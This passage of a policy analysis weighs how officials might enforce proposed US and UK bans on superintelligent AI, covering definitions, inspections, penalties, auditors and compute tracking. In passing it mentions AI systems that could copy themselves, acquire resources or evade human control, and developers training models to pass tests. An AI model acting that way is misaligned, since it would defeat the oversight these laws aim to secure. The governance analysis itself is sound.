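The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require frontier developers to assess and disclose risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the Kill Switch Act seems to leave out. As under that bill, though, an official would decide whether to use it.

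As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan has been rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet agreed and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for all these bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before he joins the House leadership in January. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

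President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators if all vote, so even a bill that every Democrat supported would need 11 Republicans in the Senate. The Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills already have Republican sponsors. The superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass in the old Congress, according to the Associated Press, and would need many more Republicans than it has attracted.

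## Whether officials would soften an absolute rule on frontier AI

No government has yet enforced an absolute ban on developing frontier AI, so any answer has to be inferred from other fields. In those fields, officials often softened absolute rules, most easily early on, when they were interpreting a definition or choosing whom to inspect. A ban on superintelligence would leave officials a lot of discretion at that stage. But it would cover only a few closely watched companies, so a known violation would be hard to ignore.

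*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects regulators to soften an AI rule even where it requires an outcome and seems to allow no excuses. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that broke the rule despite following the guidance need only fix the problem. Regulators also struggle to justify a heavy penalty for a single failure, because nobody can prevent every one. The duty ends up close to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

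### A model just over the line

Suppose Congress has passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, and companies would then need a charter from a new Department of AI to build or sell them. Suppose the pause has since ended, and a company with a charter has trained a model that is better than its last one at office work, programming and finding security flaws. Officials face the same six decisions as with the plating works.

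Officials first have to decide whether a model is a superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The answer can depend on which humans they compare it with. A model might beat an average adult in 80 of 100 kinds of work, an experienced professional in 45 and the best specialist in ten. It would then be illegal only if officials compared it with the average adult. An official worried about the consequences of a ban could choose the professional instead, without mentioning those consequences.

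A British bill avoids this comparison. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer's help, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. But an official could read "circumvent" broadly or narrowly, applying it to a model that hacks well enough to evade the police or waiting for one that might defeat the army.

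Under either definition, officials need test results, and the company has nearly all of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Governments now depend mostly on companies' consent. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for American developers to share models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models only with developers' voluntary cooperation.

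ControlAI's draft would give inspectors much stronger powers. They could enter a company's premises, demand access to a model and test it. They could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, so that it could not train its next model to pass. However, under the draft the minister "may" authorise an inspection but is never required to.

Suppose testers do look, and find that the model beats professionals in 53 kinds of work. The company offers to retrain it until it is worse at four of them, which would bring the total down to 49. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise both the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other frontier systems, so an official could accept the retraining as a removal of capabilities and close the case. This is less reassuring than a filter at the plating works, because the company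 may keep a copy of the original model, and further training might restore the lost capabilities.

During the three months of retraining, the company asks to keep using the model for its own research, and officials have to decide whether to escalate. Under the British draft, the minister could issue an emergency direction to stop, but she would first have to consider how it would affect the company's lawful activities and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. So although a developer charged with deliberately building a superintelligence could not use the benefits of its work as a defence, a minister would have to weigh similar considerations before ordering it to stop.

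If the company misses its deadline, the American bill imposes the "corporate death penalty". It is hard to imagine officials dissolving a company over four kinds of work out of 100. Hospitals and banks that relied on the company's older, lawful models would lose them too. Creditors would expect the company to sell its assets, and the most valuable one might be the banned model.

The British draft would let a convicted company survive, but the court would have to order the destruction of whatever the company had used to develop the system, including computing infrastructure, unless investigators needed it. A judge might well balk at destroying a data centre worth billions of dollars because of one model, and a court that can't reduce a penalty has more reason to avoid convicting.

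Finally, if a rival state seemed close to building a similar system, the president could announce that the government would not enforce the ban for a year. President Trump announced similar pauses in enforcing the TikTok ban. Someone who fears extinction would struggle to challenge the announcement in court, because judges generally require an injury particular to the plaintiff, and everyone shares the risk of extinction.

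### Reasons to expect leniency

The vague definition is probably the most important reason, because it lets officials be lenient without admitting it. The EPA had similar freedom when it decided what "an ample margin of safety" meant for air pollutants. But everyone agreed on how to measure vinyl chloride in the air and argued only about how much was safe, whereas AI companies can dispute the measurement as well as the limit.

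Officials would also depend on what developers told them, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Boeing's engineers had designed the software that caused the crashes, whereas an AI developer often learns what its model can do only by testing it, so even an honest company may tell the regulator too little. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, gaps in regulators' information and concentrated resources all make regulatory capture more likely, and that AI has all three. Policymakers who know they lack knowledge turn to experts, and the companies that employ those experts have an interest in what they advise.

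Some of those experts will move between the regulator and developers. In older fields, researchers looked for more lenient enforcement at agencies that recruited from industry and did not find it. But those agencies regulated many firms, while an AI official who wants a better-paid job using the same skills may have only half a dozen possible employers and will have regulated all of them.

Halting development would be expensive, and cost was much of the reason the EPA avoided listing air pollutants. A ban on future systems would be easier to accept in one respect, because it need not shut down anything already operating. Workers who lose jobs at a chemical plant can complain to their representatives, but patients wouldn't know that they might have benefited from a drug AI never discovered. Investors in AI companies, however, would know that the ban affected them, and they can afford lobbyists.

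Rivalry with China has no close counterpart in the environmental cases. The closest case is TikTok, where the government cited national security and foreign affairs as reasons not to enforce a statute. But Congress had banned TikTok because of its link to a rival state, while an official who relaxed an AI ban would be trying to keep up with a rival state. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, share part of the concern about falling behind China, although they want superintelligence banned everywhere. They oppose an American ban on new data centres because China would have no reason to follow. They still think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, since a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it.

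Politicians may also overrule the regulator. President Trump's record on TikTok and water fixtures suggests that he would be willing to suspend a statute he disliked. Political control can also make enforcement harsher. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a powerful AI regulator could retaliate against companies that had fallen out of political favour, or coerce them into working with the intelligence services. A company that pleased the officials in control might win both leniency for itself and strict enforcement against its rival.

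### Reasons to expect strictness

A regulator with only a few AI developers to watch could keep an inspector at each one all year, which India's Gujarat board could not do with 20,000 plants. But Australian agencies that regulated few firms used formal sanctions less, so having few developers may make violations easier to find while making officials slower to punish them.

Public attention should make officials stricter while it lasts. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several possible candidates for president in 2028 have published plans for AI. But attention tends to follow accidents, and a model that improves from 49 kinds of work to 53 doesn't leave victims or an obvious date for an inquiry the way a mine explosion does.

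Employees would know about a secret model before any inspector did. Some current employees of AI companies have publicly endorsed the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Like the safety directors in the coal mines Braithwaite studied, employees could tip off an inspector privately, and the ControlAI draft would encourage this by protecting people who report offences. But it would be harder for them to prove an offence than for a miner who can show an inspector the gas, because reporting a training run can prove that the company is training something but not that the result will be a superintelligence.

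Some developers have asked for limits themselves. In Kagan and Scholz's terms, they may be political citizens, who usually obey a law they consider reasonable. But Sanders's office complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its promises to pause, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A company may sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still break it if it hears that a competitor has. Laidlaw, the South Carolina polluter, asked the state to sue it to keep out a tougher plaintiff. AI companies may have better motives, but a regulator should not assume that companies that ask for rules will obey them.

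The best reason for strictness is that the harm may be irreversible. Suppose a regulator stops 90% of attempts to build a forbidden system, which would be an excellent record in pollution control. If there are ten independent attempts, its chance of stopping all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Nuclear and aviation regulators accept costly precautions because they understand this kind of risk. They also have past accidents to learn from, whereas an AI regulator would have to impose large costs to prevent something that had never happened. Its officials would be blamed at once for an unnecessary halt, but perhaps not for wrongly allowing a system that destroyed the government, since nobody might be left to blame them.

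Together, these reasons suggest that officials would be firm with a company that openly defied them and lenient with one whose model might or might not meet the definition. That leniency matters because dangerous models may not be obvious. Each model may be only slightly better than the last, just as each building project took only a little habitat from an endangered species. Officials could then end up allowing a model that Congress had banned without ever facing a case that seemed to justify stopping a company.

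### Whether the penalties are large enough

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. If that is right, the company was taking in about $178 million a day. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to earn the maximum penalty under several laws and bills. One of the bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would impose a penalty of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

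| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | $1 million a day | 8 minutes of each day |
| British draft, continuing offence | 5% of average daily turnover, or $8.9 million a day | 1.2 hours of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 2.7 hours of each day |
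| EU AI Act, duties on models | 3% of annual turnover, or $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | 7% of annual turnover, or $4.55 billion | 26 days |
| British draft, main fine | 10% of annual turnover, or $6.5 billion | 37 days |

Fines set as a percentage of turnover could be much smaller in practice. The British draft bases its main fine on turnover in the year before the offence, and AI companies have been growing very fast. If the company's turnover that year had been $10 billion, the fine would be at most $1 billion, which is less than six days of its current revenue.

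But a company's revenue greatly overstates what it gains from one violation. If the company obeyed the ban, it would still sell its lawful models, and it has to pay for computing and staff out of what the forbidden model earns. Suppose the forbidden model would add 10% to revenue and the company would keep 30% of that increase after costs. The company would then gain $5.3 million a day, or $1.95 billion a year. A penalty of $1 million a day would not deter it, but one of $20 million a day would.

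Another advantage of daily penalties for defying an order is that the government already knows who is defying it. The government may not detect a secret project, so on Becker's reasoning, a fine of $6.5 billion would deter a gain of $1.95 billion only if the chance of punishment were above 30%. A 3% fine would equal the year's gain, so it would not deter the company even if punishment were certain.

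These sums leave out what the company hopes to earn later. Managers who expect superintelligence to dominate the economy, or who fear that a competitor will build it first, might regard any of these fines as affordable. Prison is harder to accept. The American bill provides for up to 20 years and the British draft for up to life, though prosecutors would have to find the responsible people and, under the British draft, prove intent or recklessness. Even the threat of prison may not deter fully informed managers who believe they are about to change the world, so early detection matters more than the size of the fine.

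### Remedies and their costs

#### Measurable thresholds

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) should target measurable warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help, rather than a feared outcome. If a law forbids whatever could cause human extinction, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. The essay recommends making companies strictly liable for the warning signs, which it compares to the amounts that nuclear inspectors watch for, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Without measurable limits, it predicts, company lawyers will identify the grey areas and companies will treat fines as a cost of doing business.

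The comparison is useful, but it makes AI testing look more precise than it is. Laboratories can agree on the weight of a plutonium sample, whereas a model's score can depend on the tools and time that testers give it. Computing power is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's capability as methods improve. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Part of that saving presumably came from cheaper hardware, but a fixed limit on computing would still allow more capable models every year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each revision would give companies a chance to lobby.

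A threshold can also cover too much. The British draft forbids work designed to produce a "material improvement" in certain skills, including hacking and manipulating people. Developers have good reasons to improve some of these skills, for example to find security flaws before criminals do. If almost every new model broke the law, officials would have to choose which companies to pursue, so the precise rule would give them more discretion.

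The draft's separate ban on automating AI research has the opposite weakness. It applies only if a system determines or materially influences the work and no person has specified or approved the objectives and methods before each stage. A company might comply by paying someone to click "approve" each time. The draft's definition of dangerous skills discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, and the ban could do the same.

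#### Duties to act

Congress could replace "may" with "must", but the effect would depend on which action it required. If officials must halt a model once they find that it is a superintelligence, they have a reason to avoid making that finding, as the EPA had a reason not to list pollutants. A duty to test every model above a stated size within 60 days would be safer, because courts are fairly good at enforcing deadlines, but scarce testers would have to spend time on models that are obviously harmless.

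The charter system goes further by requiring companies to get approval before they go ahead. If the department delays, the company has to wait, whereas the public bore the risk when the EPA delayed. But officials may not enforce the requirement. The FDA let manufacturers sell e-cigarettes for years without the approval the law required. The new department would also be under great pressure to approve models quickly once companies had spent billions of dollars on them.

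#### Auditors and published reasons

Auditors whom the developer does not choose or pay would make the rule less dependent on officials' goodwill and give officials better information. Gujarat's experiment suggests assigning them at random, paying them from a central pool and rechecking some of their work. This would be harder for frontier models than for pollution readings, which an engineer and a laboratory could recheck. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and those who can may have worked for the developer or want to. Every outsider with access is also another person who could leak a dangerous system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests that regulators employ their own machine-learning experts and make officials wait before joining a developer. The waiting period would make these experts harder to recruit, unless the government paid them much more.

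Published reasons for leniency would let outsiders check whether officials applied the same standard to every company. The British draft would require a minister to explain to Parliament why she was renewing an emergency direction, but not why she had declined to give one. It would also let her disclose only high-level conclusions from inspectors' tests, to prevent companies from learning how to pass them. This secrecy is sensible, but it would stop the public from checking a lenient decision. A parliamentary committee could read the full reasons in private, though its members would need technical advice and voters would have to trust them.

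#### Private suits and smaller sanctions

If officials refuse to act, a private plaintiff could ask a court to enforce the ban. A competitor would be well placed to sue, because it understands the technology and loses customers to a company that cheats. But it would also be tempted to sue over a harmless model to delay a rival or get access to its secrets. Congress could limit private suits to clear duties, such as reporting a training run or submitting a model for testing. That would reduce abuse, but officials would still decide the most important question, whether a model is a superintelligence.

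Sanctions short of dissolution would make punishment more believable. A regulator could

- stop one training run,
- cap the computing power a company may use,
- seize and destroy a model, or
- bar the responsible executives from the industry.

Lesser penalties would let officials respond to a late report without threatening to close the company. They would also make it easier for officials to disguise leniency, since stopping one training run for a month looks like action. Congress could reduce this danger by setting a minimum response to a few serious acts, such as hiding a model from inspectors, and leaving the rest to officials' judgement.

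The British draft takes a similar approach to self-reporting. It would require the government to make rules so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting accidents, but the rules would protect only those who could show that they had taken prescribed precautions. This deliberate leniency is probably worth having, because a developer that discovers an alarming ability should not have to choose between telling the government and staying in business. But a company could abuse the arrangement by working towards the forbidden system, taking every listed precaution, and calling the result an accident.

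### Principles, a ban, or neither

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed starting with broad duties instead of detailed rules or a ban. Developers would have to follow principles such as keeping their systems "safe and secure", and regulators and third parties would closely monitor how they did so. Governments would urgently build expertise and probably write more specific rules later.

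There are good reasons to regulate by principle rather than by detailed rule. A detailed rule can become outdated within months and encourage companies to tick boxes, and the people who know most about new safety methods work for developers. A principle also makes officials' discretion lawful. An official who accepts a company's imperfect precautions would be softening an absolute ban, but under a duty to be "safe" she is applying the statute and can explain her reasoning openly.

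The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong. For example, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. That is plausible when officials can see the practices, but much less so if they don't know which models the company is using internally. The plan to tighten rules with experience also seems to depend on early mistakes being ones that people can survive and learn from.

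Relying on cooperation has another drawback if the same officials must also punish. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which discusses British policy, reports a dispute over whether AISI should become the regulator. Some people fear that this would damage its work with developers, who now let it test their models voluntarily. The paper suggests keeping AISI as a source of expertise for a separate, independent regulator. That would protect AISI's access only if developers believed that what they told it would not be used against them, but a regulator would be weak if it couldn't use the best evidence.

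Supporters of a strict ban think the danger is too great for this kind of gradual learning. Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide prohibition, with countries monitoring each other and penalising any that break it. The measures they suggest escalate from export controls to sanctions to a right of self-defence, and so resemble an enforcement pyramid for states. The agreements would take effect only when enough countries had joined, to avoid leaving one country at a disadvantage.

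This removes some of the pressure to soften a national ban, because officials could no longer say that a rival was free to continue. But it depends on governments accepting inspections of a strategically valuable technology. ControlAI's British draft would restrict AI research before other countries agreed to do so, which is slightly awkward for the group because Leahy and Alfour warn America against limiting the ingredients of superintelligence unilaterally. The positions may be compatible, since their essay concerns the United States, where far more frontier development takes place.

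British ministers have rejected the bill for now. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills introduced by individual MPs rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

A sceptic could object that officials can't verify compliance with either a ban or broad principles. If officials don't know what a company's systems do, they can't tell whether the company has kept them safe or whether a model is a superintelligence. Better principles or stricter prohibitions would not change this.

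The objection is strongest against rules that depend on a model's abilities. Officials are more likely to notice a very large training run. The British draft would require designated suppliers of computing power to record who uses it, how much they use and, if known, what for. A developer might split a run between suppliers or find a more efficient method, but thousands of chips would be harder to hide than a surprising test result.

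Before choosing between a ban and broad principles, governments could test how much officials can verify. Developers would prepare 20 models under secure conditions and give ten of them a forbidden but fairly harmless ability, such as getting around a particular kind of simulated lock. Inspectors would try to identify those ten without the developers' help. If they found nine and wrongly flagged none of the others, a ban based on abilities would be worth considering. If they did little better than chance, legislators would be wiser to regulate the supply of computing power while inspectors learned how to test.
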